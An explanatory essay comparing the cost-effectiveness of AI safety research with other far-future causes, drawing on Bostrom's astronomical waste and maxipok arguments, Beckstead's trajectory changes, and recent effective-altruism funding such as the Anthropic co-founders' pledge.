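# Cost-effectiveness of AI safety research and its rivals when the far future is very large

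## What is being compared, and who first asked?

People in the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them focus on the far future because it could hold an astronomical number of lives, so even a slight improvement in humanity's prospects might outweigh almost any ordinary good deed. They disagree about which improvement to fund. Technical research on making artificial intelligence safe has been a leading candidate since the early 2010s, and its supporters have had to argue for it over teaching people to reason better, recruiting new researchers, shaping AI policy, and preventing other catastrophes such as pandemics.

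A donor who cares about the whole of the future and has $1 million to give can put a rough price on some of the options. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, split between independent research and people moving into the field from other careers. The price of recruitment is a little more exact. In *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, Howard and Tremlett (2025) asked charities that question, and Ryan Kidd answered for MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, that each additional fellow cost $40,800. At that price, $1 million would fund 24 fellows. The cost per fellow may now be higher, because for a later 2026 intake MATS Research offered a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks,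 up to $16,000 a month of computing. For rationality training, CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, charges between $1,900 and $4,900 for a workshop of four and a half days. The donor could buy about 200 places at the top price, or eight full workshops.

AI policy work and pandemic prevention have no such unit. A million dollars pays some analysts for some years, and whether they change anything depends on who listens to them. In pandemic prevention, a million dollars is also a small addition to existing spending. The United States alone spends around $8 billion a year, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website.

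Real donors now face this choice with far more than a million dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving, a foundation close to effective altruism that was formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Pledges take time to become grants, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all of the money will go to work on the far future. Anthropic also plans a charitable fund, but Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that the company intends to keep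 its AI safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 100 lives. By this measure, it beats a grant that is certain to save 50.

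Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. In 2026 GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, made its largest grant ever. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the money should fund the distribution of about 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but GiveWell thinks 46 million of them would have reached people anyway. The grant therefore costs $3 per net distributed, but $6 per net that would not otherwise have reached people.

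Cost-effectiveness is the good that an action adds, divided by its cost. GiveWell expects the Congo grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. At that rate the donor's million would avert about 240 deaths. Comparing this figure with the earlier prices is a little unfair to the other options, because it is the price of an outcome, while the earlier prices are for inputs (person-years, fellows and workshop places).

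The marginal return is what one more dollar or worker adds, given what others are already contributing. It can differ greatly from the average return. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of a cause to which 1,000 people have each contributed 10 units of value, while the next person would add 5. A newcomer who relied on the average of 10 would overestimate their own contribution by a factor of two. So the problem that deserves the most resources overall may be a poor place for the next dollar if many people are already working on it.

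The same gap appears in CFAR's costs. Its fees cover the workshops and about half of the organisation's running costs, and donations and grants cover the rest. The average cost per participant is therefore higher than the average fee, but the cost of filling one more empty place is probably lower. What a million dollars of rationality training buys depends on which of these costs the donor means.

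### MIRI and Friendly AI

For this donor in 2013, "technical AI research" mostly meant the work of one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to see that such a system might not share human values, and he turned most of the institute's research to that problem.

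He called the solution Friendly AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explain it using the concept of a utility function, a rule an agent uses to score possible outcomes and choose among them. They argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any utility function, and that almost any of them would give it reason to take the resources people live on. The task is to write human, or at least humane, values into the function before anyone switches the machine on. The problems they list are abstract, such as how an agent can keep its goals when its whole picture of the world changes, and how to extract a consistent set of values from people's inconsistent behavior. Nobody had a machine of this kind to experiment on, so the work was largely mathematics and philosophy.

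MIRI had only just settled on this programme. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, recalled moving from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year, in part because he expected no one else to start the technical work, which is a judgement about counterfactual impact. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself building the first Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser hoped that this would prove unnecessary, so they compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would build one "as necessary". A donor to Friendly AI research in 2013 was thus funding theorems, and perhaps also the possibility that a nonprofit would later try to build a superintelligence.

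AI safety research today is broader and more practical. Most of it deals with AI systems that already exist. Researchers examine the inner workings of trained models, train them to behave as intended, and attack them to find out how they fail. Companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have teams for it. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of people working on the alignment problem, which is roughly the old Friendly AI problem under a new name, at a few thousand. MIRI's mathematical approach survives as a small speciality. Muehlhauser's reason for starting, that no one else would, no longer holds for the field as a whole. Because both the work and the number of people doing it have changed, an estimate of what Friendly AI research was worth in 2013 is weak evidence of what safety research is worth now.

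MIRI once represented technical research in this debate, but it has since switched to one of the rivals. Its leaders grew pessimistic around 2020 about solving the problem in time, and they now call for a halt to AI development until somebody does. By autumn 2026, MIRI was publishing policy memos and news analysis.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

Scholars at Oxford formalized effective altruism, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now take part. Participants fund malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, and work on AI, and they expect one another to justify their choices with evidence and arithmetic.

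The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a blog that came out of essays Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Its members try to notice and correct errors in their own thinking, and CFAR set out to teach this skill. The overlap with AI safety was deliberate. Anna Salamon, a former MIRI researcher, writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, at first on Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated.

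### How the question arose

The two groups were arguing about money well before 2013. In an email conversation that MIRI (2014) published, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky recalls debating with LessWrong readers around 2009 whether to support MIRI or the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that buys the nets. He found many of them unreasonable on the subject. In August 2010, readers argued again in the comments on GiveWell's blog. One asked how a donor could be confident that a charity against existential risk was effective at all, since its attempts to reduce the risk might bring about the end of life.

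Muehlhauser made the case for Friendly AI research as a form of effective altruism in a short post on MIRI's blog in June 2013. He argued that superintelligent machines will probably determine how the far future goes, so the best way to influence the future is to influence them. He acknowledged that malaria nets and cash transfers are already hard to evaluate, and that attempts to shape the far future are even harder to evaluate.

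GiveWell's work on the Congo grant gives an idea of how much harder it is to measure the effect of research against extinction. Its researchers could compare child deaths in neighbouring households on either side of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They could also track use as the nets wore out. More than 80% of infants slept under one just after a campaign, but only around 50% did two years later. Even then, the researchers called their data on malaria deaths imprecise. Research against extinction allows no similar comparison, because it is meant to protect all of humanity and so leaves no group without it.

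Muehlhauser also named the ways in which he might be wrong. One was that Friendly AI research might not, at that time, be an especially efficient way to influence the development of superintelligence. He listed the interventions that might do better:

- research on AI risk strategy, which covers such questions as how to prevent an arms race and which technologies make the danger worse;
- better technological forecasting;
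- improving science in general;
- improving and spreading effective altruism and rationality;
- "many others", which he left unnamed.

Every rival on this list is another way to get a good outcome from superintelligent AI. The list leaves out pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids because a donor who turns to those has chosen to work on a different danger. Muehlhauser knew that this comparison was also unsettled, and he and Bostrom included it among the questions for strategic research in their 2014 article.

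### Three questions in one

A donor who wants to rank the options has to ask how much the future is worth, how much an action changes it, and what the action costs. For an action that works by making existential catastrophe less likely, the answers fit together in one line:

expected good per dollar = V × Δp ÷ C

Here V is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, Δp is how much the action lowers the probability of catastrophe, and C is the cost.

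Some invented numbers show why it helps to keep the three separate. Suppose that a million dollars of AI research lowers the probability of catastrophe by two in a billion, and a million dollars of pandemic prevention lowers it by one in a billion. If V is 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today, the AI research saves 16 lives in expectation and the pandemic work saves 8. The same money spent on malaria nets saves more, about 240. If V is a trillion lives, the AI research saves 2,000 and the pandemic work 1,000, so nets now save the fewest. AI research is still exactly twice as good as pandemic prevention, because V multiplies both figures and cancels out when they are compared.

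Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2013, in a passage reprinted in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015). To choose between two projects against existential risk, he wrote, one should estimate what a little more effort would add to each, and the unit should probably be the "probability of an ok outcome" rather than lives saved. The ranking then depends on Δp and C, unless one option would make the future better without making it more likely to arrive. In that case V matters too, because the donor has to estimate how much better. MATS and CFAR can tell a donor what a fellow or a workshop place costs, but neither has a figure for how much that fellow or place lowers the chance of catastrophe.

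## What does a very large future imply about priorities?

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), is the best-known attempt to estimate V, the value of the future. Bostrom started with the losses from delay, asking how many people could have been supported by the energy of stars that are burning now with nobody around to use it. His title has become the usual name for the value lost when humanity reaches the resources of the reachable universe late or never uses them well.

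### Counting the lives

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could run human minds on computers, and worked out how many minds the stars could power.

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion).
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so all the stars together could supply 10^55.
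3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 minds running at the same time.
4. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives.

A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

The second step is the weakest. The figure of 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about computers that nobody knows how to build, and many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. Bostrom therefore gave another estimate that doesn't rely on computers. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10^13 lives. The computer-based estimate is 10^15 times higher. Bostrom accepted the gap because his argument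 required only that the numbers be huge.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom argued that a very large future makes preventing existential catastrophe a higher priority than speeding up technology. If each second of delay in settling space means at least ten trillion fewer lives, speeding up technology should do more good than almost any charity. But humanity might never settle space at all, and an existential catastrophe would eliminate nearly all of the future's value, far more than would be lost through delay.

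The exchange rate between the two is easy to derive. Suppose that the future would produce v units of value a year for T years. A delay of D years loses v × D. Lowering existential risk by d gains d × v × T in expectation. The loss and the gain are equal when

D = d × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and d is one percentage point, D is 10 million years. This is why Bostrom could say that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The delays people could cause last years or decades. On the same numbers, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least one in a hundred million.

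Because the rate v has dropped out of the equation, the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10^23 people or 10^38 minds. It depends only on the length of the future, and even a fairly short future favours safety. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a future of one million years, the lifespan of a typical species. Bringing all progress forward by a year is then worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

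Another weakness in the case for speed is that Bostrom's calculation assumes the future ends at a fixed time, so that an earlier start means more years in space. But progress might bring the end closer, for instance by leading sooner to a weapon that nobody survives. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that, in this case, advancing everything by a year only removes one year at today's quality of life. He does not claim to know whether the end is more likely to be fixed or to move closer. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a chance of just over 10% that the end is fixed would be enough to make faster progress worthwhile on average.

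These conclusions depend on counting people who do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive, who will die of old age if medicine does not improve, and he is therefore much more willing to accept risk to get superintelligence sooner.

### The 2013 version and maxipok

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what an existential catastrophe would destroy. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone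 rules out all the history that could have followed.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives leaves out space travel and computer-based minds. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) would therefore save a hundred million lives in expectation.

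He then gave two larger figures for the reachable universe. Biological humans could live at least 10^34 years in total, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years. Computer-based minds would raise the total to 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

These numbers led Bostrom to a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also futures in which humanity stops developing for good, or reaches the highest level of technology and then uses it badly. One of his examples is a rich world run by machines that feel nothing, with nobody left to enjoy the wealth.

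Bostrom did not offer maxipok as an absolute principle, since other things matter morally too. He also distinguished it from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so a person who followed that rule would assume that extinction was near and spend the remaining time having fun.

### An error in the most quoted sentence

In the most quoted sentence of the 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that the figure of 10^52 lives has only a 1% chance of being correct. Even then, he writes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much" as saving a billion people.

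The inputs do not give that result. A billionth is 10^-9, and both 1% and one percentage point are 10^-2, so the expected number of lives is

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^30

A hundred billion times a billion is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20. Bostrom's inputs give 10^30, so his sentence understates his case by a factor of ten billion. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked about the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. Another reader confirmed the figure of 10^30, and someone suggested that Bostrom might have meant the old British billion, which is a million million. The numbers would still disagree, because the inputs would then give 10^24 and the stated result would be 10^26.

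The paper makes a smaller slip of the same kind. Bostrom equates 10^54 years of simulated life with 10^71 computer operations, but at 10^17 operations per second, those years would take about 3 × 10^78 operations.

The sentence kept circulating anyway. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) reproduces a passage in which a critic quotes it and then restates it as saving 100 billion more lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people. This changes "a hundred billion times as much" to "a hundred billion more", which makes the number smaller again. None of these mistakes affects Bostrom's conclusion, because 10^30, 10^20 and 10^11 are all far more than a billion lives.

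### Beckstead's argument

Bostrom dealt with his assumptions about value quickly. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, wrote a doctoral dissertation about them. He argued that what matters most for the world as a whole, in expectation, is to do what is best for the path along which our descendants will develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He called his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument":

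1. Humanity, or whatever valuable successors it has, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things humanity could do would shape that future to a degree that is not ridiculously small. Making it one millionth better, in expectation, would be enough.
4. If the future is that valuable and humanity can shape it to that degree, then shaping it well is what matters most.

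Beckstead called his arguments speculative. He said he did not have great confidence in the thesis, but thought it could well be true and deserved more attention than it got. He was writing about the world's priorities and left open how much anyone is obliged to sacrifice for future generations.

For the length of the future, he gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it managed that, he gave it at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives

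1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years

He conceded that any number here would be arbitrary, and chose 1% because he thought a lower figure would be overconfident. Almost all of the total comes from the one-in-10,000 chance of settling other stars. A 1% chance of a billion years on Earth adds only 10 million expected years.

Concluding that a long future would be valuable requires four further assumptions. Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, gives each a value, and adds the values up. This works only if a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one (Additionality), and if the value a period adds does not depend on what happens in the others (Period Independence).

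Beckstead defends the second of these with a story. World leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a vast and happy civilisation in an unreachable part of the universe planted life on Earth. He thinks it would be absurd for the leaders to conclude that the system now matters less because the universe has already had plenty of good lives. That conclusion would follow from the view that extra lives count for less and less.

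Temporal Impartiality is the assumption that a period's value does not depend on when it occurs. Many economists reject it and discount future benefits. Beckstead answers with an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. A discount rate of 5% a year would make an injury 110 years from now less than a hundredth as bad as the same injury ten years from now, which is hard to believe.

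Finally, Risk Neutrality means that a gamble is worth its expected value. Beckstead needs this principle because any given project will probably make no difference to the fate of civilisation. He also thought it led to a paradox when infinite values are involved, and he had no solution.

Beckstead then distinguished three kinds of benefit. Proximate benefits are fairly quick and predictable, such as the better life a child has after being cured of blindness. If the child grows up to be more productive and the economy grows a little faster as a result, the cure has also sped up development, moving the world sooner along a path it would have taken anyway. Beckstead puts the invention of the light bulb mainly in these two groups, since somebody else would have invented it if Edison had not. A trajectory change alters the path itself, and preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case.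 His examples of trajectory changes include the US Constitution, which could easily have been a different document and is now difficult to amend.

Beckstead compares three kinds of benefit, assuming that civilisation has an expected future of 10 billion years. Lowering existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century go twice as well would be a spectacular achievement, but it adds the equivalent of only one century. Speeding up development might gain a few decades at best. Beckstead concluded that trajectory changes matter most. This is broader than maxipok (maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe), because some trajectory changes bring lasting improvements without averting a catastrophe.

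### Why the size of the future cancels

Bostrom and Beckstead both compared work on the far future with something else. When a donor instead compares any two projects that reduce existential risk, V cancels out, as it did in the invented comparison between AI research and pandemic prevention.

If one project lowers the risk by d₁ at a cost of c₁, and the other lowers it by d₂ at a cost of c₂, the first is better per dollar by a factor of

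(V × d₁ ÷ c₁) ÷ (V × d₂ ÷ c₂) = (d₁ ÷ c₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ c₂)

Only the reduction in risk that each project buys per dollar remains.

For example, suppose one project costs $10 million and lowers existential risk by one in a million, while another costs $2 million and lowers it by one in two million. The first lowers risk by 10^-13 per dollar and the second by 2.5 × 10^-13. The table gives the expected lives saved per dollar for three values of V and, for comparison, for GiveWell's malaria nets, which cost about $4,100 per death averted.

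| Lives at stake (V) | Malaria nets | $10 million project | $2 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 0.00024 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| 10^16 (Earth only) | 0.00024 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 10^52 (computer-based minds) | 0.00024 | 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^39 |

The $2 million project is 2.5 times as cost-effective as the other in every row, so only the comparison with the nets changes. At these invented prices, both projects are more cost-effective than the nets even if only people alive today count. If the projects bought a thousand times less risk reduction per dollar, the nets would be far more cost-effective in the top row but still far less so in the other two. The size of V can therefore determine whether to fund existential-risk work over nets, but not which existential-risk work to fund.

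Much of the philosophical disagreement about the future cancels along with V. Two donors may disagree about V, perhaps enormously, because only one of them discounts the future, or because one thinks a future with 10^52 lives is only ten times as good as a future with 10^16. They will still rank the two projects in the same order, provided both judge them only by their effect on existential risk. Ord finds something similar when he compares other kinds of lasting change. The unknown length of the future often cancels, so the comparison depends on which change is larger in percentage terms.

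Some people in effective altruism already make the comparison without V. In 2021 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much the movement should be willing to pay to remove 0.01% of existential risk. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), the same user was comfortable with $100 million, leaned weakly against $1 billion, and opposed spending far more than $10 billion. At $100 million, a project that eliminated a one-in-a-million risk, which is Ord's estimate for asteroids this century, would be worth $1 million. The user called these thoughts "very fragile" and later suspected that reducing the risk costs more than the numbers imply.

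*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* shows how V can obscure this kind of information. Its author collected several such price limits, and the median was a reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, close to the invented figure for the $2 million project. Multiplying by 1.40 × 10^52 lives gives 3.04 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar, a conclusion that the author once found natural and now doubts. The result is so large almost entirely because of V, but only the reduction per dollar would help a donor choose between two projects. That figure comes from prices people said they would accept, and nobody has measured how much a dollar actually reduces the risk.

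### Where the cancellation can fail

Ranking projects by risk removed per dollar assumes that the donor can spend any leftover money equally well. A donor with $10 million who can fund the $2 million project only once, and has no good use for the other $8 million, should choose the $10 million project because it removes twice as much risk.

Each project's reduction in risk must also be measured as a reduction in total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 10% risk from AI and an independent 1% risk from pandemics. Cutting the pandemic risk by one in a million helps only if AI does not destroy the future anyway, so it raises the overall chance of survival by 0.9 in a million. The same cut in the AI risk raises it by 0.99 in a million. The AI cut is therefore worth 10% more, because the other danger is smaller. Dangers that humanity would face only after surviving these two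 reduce the value of both projects equally, so they cancel out of the comparison along with the rest of V. They include what Bostrom calls "subsequent ruination", in which humanity reaches the highest level of technology with good prospects and then permanently loses those prospects.

A donor who expects survivors of one danger to build a better world than survivors of another needs a separate value for each future, V₁ and V₂, but only their ratio affects how the donor ranks work on the two dangers. If both values are a trillion times larger than the donor thought, the ranking stays the same.

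### Charity that also changes the risk

The table leaves out any effect of malaria nets on existential risk. They probably have some, since the people they save go on to work, vote, invent things and have children. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on total existential risk, good or bad, than through its direct benefit.

By the table's numbers, if V is 10^16 lives, such an effect only has to change existential risk by 2.4 × 10^-14 to matter as much as the 240 or so deaths that a million dollars of nets averts. Any larger effect would matter more than those deaths, and if it raised the risk, the grant would do harm on balance. So ordinary charity does not automatically rank last. A donor who believes in a huge V has to judge it by the same standard as AI research, which is how much it lowers existential risk per dollar.

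In the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser gives an example of how a health intervention could benefit the far future. Curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, who might help humanity through a dangerous century. He does not think this likely and offers it only as an illustration.

This way of thinking changed Beckstead's priorities, sometimes uncomfortably. He came to find it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries are more productive and innovate more. To decide where to give, a donor would also need to compare the cost of saving a life in each.

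He also roughly calculated how faster development might reduce the danger of nuclear war. He assumed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If the world got through the same stage of development in 99 years instead of 100, the danger would fall by a hundredth, reducing extinction risk by 10^-8. With 10 billion expected years at stake, that is worth 100 years of civilisation. Beckstead accepted that someone else might do a similar calculation and find a loss of 100 years.

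Even if the gain is real, it would be expensive. Ord suggests that advancing all progress by a year may take about a year's work by everyone alive. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so Beckstead's reduction of 10^-8 would cost about $100 trillion, or 10^-22 per dollar. The hypothetical $10 million project achieves a billion times more per dollar. These estimates multiply several guesses together, and a charity with an unusually large influence on progress could do much better than average. But a charity that affects existential risk only by slightly speeding up the world's development would have to be very unusual to compete.

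## Is lowering existential risk the only way to improve the far future?

Ranking projects by the existential risk they remove per dollar gives no credit to a project that leaves the risk alone and makes the surviving future better. Beckstead thought that supporters of existential-risk work had overlooked such projects. In May 2013 he restated the astronomical waste argument in six steps, to show where it leaves them out:

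1. In expectation, humanity's influence on the future is astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large too.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions lower existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. If making the most of that potential matters most, and some actions lower existential risk in this way, then the best action depends mainly on how much each one lowers existential risk.
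6. Therefore, the best action depends mainly on how much each one lowers existential risk.

Beckstead could find no good support for the fifth step. He agreed that preventing extinction would do more good than a change in social norms that made the future one millionth better. But the next dollar can sometimes do more good on the smaller problem, depending on how crowded and difficult each problem is and whether some part of it is unusually promising.

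He replaced existential risk in the last three steps with humanity's development trajectory, so that which action is best depends mainly on how it changes that trajectory. The new argument still covers existential catastrophes and is harder to deny, but he admitted that it is less focused, because many more things can change the trajectory than can end it.

### Why a small change might last

A small improvement matters on this scale only if it persists. Beckstead borrowed the idea of path dependence from the social sciences, where it describes an arrangement that could easily have been different but is now hard to change. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. It suited typewriters, many people learned it, and now everybody gains from using the same layout. Beckstead thought the rise of Christianity and the writings of Karl Marx had similar effects on a larger scale.

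Later generations can fix most of the problems they inherit, but Beckstead saw two exceptions. If values change, later people may not recognise a problem as a problem, and if a bad standard becomes entrenched, replacing it may cost too much. He acknowledged that the effects would need to last far longer than any keyboard layout.

In a later article for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead argued that trajectory changes should matter even to people who see no value in creating extra lives. In a case he takes from Parfit, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects who is born, so none of the later people would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Almost everyone still thinks the community chose badly. Beckstead added that the choice seems a hundred times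 as important if a hundred times as many people live with the consequences. Someone who accepts both points can care a great deal about the far future even if they are indifferent to extinction.

### Targeted and broad interventions

A targeted intervention, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, is aimed at a specific risk. A broad one improves general capacities, for example through economic growth, education or better political institutions. Telling powerful people about the importance of the far future falls somewhere in between.

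Beckstead thought his adjustment favoured broad interventions. He argued that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on predicting it. People can list the largest existential risks and look for a response to each, but nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Even someone who knew in advance that the US Constitution would matter for centuries would have had trouble saying what to do about it.

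He saw drawbacks to both kinds of plan. Targeted plans often involve many speculative steps, and people working on AI risk often had little idea whether they were making progress. Broad plans rest on assumptions about the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds, and the size of those effects is extremely hard to estimate. The problem with broad plans is probably more serious than he allowed. If nobody can foresee which trajectory changes better schooling will cause, a donor has to rely on the reasonable prediction that educated people will cause more good changes than bad ones.

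### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead published Bostrom's reply to a draft alongside the article. Bostrom complained that a philosopher can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state.

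According to Bostrom, the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. He gave two reasons to expect this: extinction is all or nothing, and civilisations that are good enough might all converge on the best path over time. He conceded that a donor needs a more complicated calculation if futures vary smoothly in quality, and he thought humanity's values and ability to coordinate might affect the future smoothly. Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question.

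Bostrom added that maxipok does not favour direct methods over indirect ones. He was right to separate the choice of goal from the choice of method, and doing so weakens the link Beckstead drew between trajectory changes and broad work. For example, a treaty clause on who may own other star systems would be a targeted attempt to make the future better if humanity survives, while better relations between the great powers would be a broad way to make extinction less likely.

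### Splitting an action's value in two

The fullest attack on maxipok so far is Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Guive Assadi and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which the donor simply wastes the money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, then

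gain from x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest is the gain from improving the future that survivors get.

They apply this to an imagined world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. On a scale where the future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives, the sum is

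(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Maxipok recommends the government, although it leaves the world four points worse off.

The result depends heavily on the danger passing. If the same 1% risk returned every century and only the government could remove it, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without the government. That loss of about 6% is already bigger than the 5% loss from the government, and it would keep growing. So a person who expects existential risk to stay high has much more reason to accept a permanent sacrifice for safety than one who expects it to fall soon.

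### Do futures come in only two kinds?

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that could still justify maxipok "Dichotomy". It is the assumption that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does. In that case, the only change big enough to matter is a move from the low value to the high one. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

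Bostrom suggests convergence, which would require nearly any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of what is possible to go on and achieve 90%. Great wealth might make this more likely, because once people's selfish wants are met, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Some selfish wants also never run out, such as many people's wish to be the richest person alive. And people with sincere moral aims may have the wrong ones and act on them, for example by spending the resources of the cosmos on temples to their god.

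Dichotomy might also be true if value has a low ceiling. Hardly anyone would swap a restored Earth with a hundred billion very happy people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, which suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, and high enough that today's world is not near it. There also seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If all of them became hells, the loss could exceed the best possible gain by a factor of more than 10^22, so even a tiny chance of this would make survival bad in expectation. Someone who held this view might want to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

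The remaining argument is that the best use of matter and energy may be over a thousand times as valuable as nearly all the other likely uses. A civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it was. As evidence that value can vary this much, MacAskill and Assadi quote Bertrand Russell, who would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because we can't learn much from this evidence about what a civilisation could do with a galaxy.

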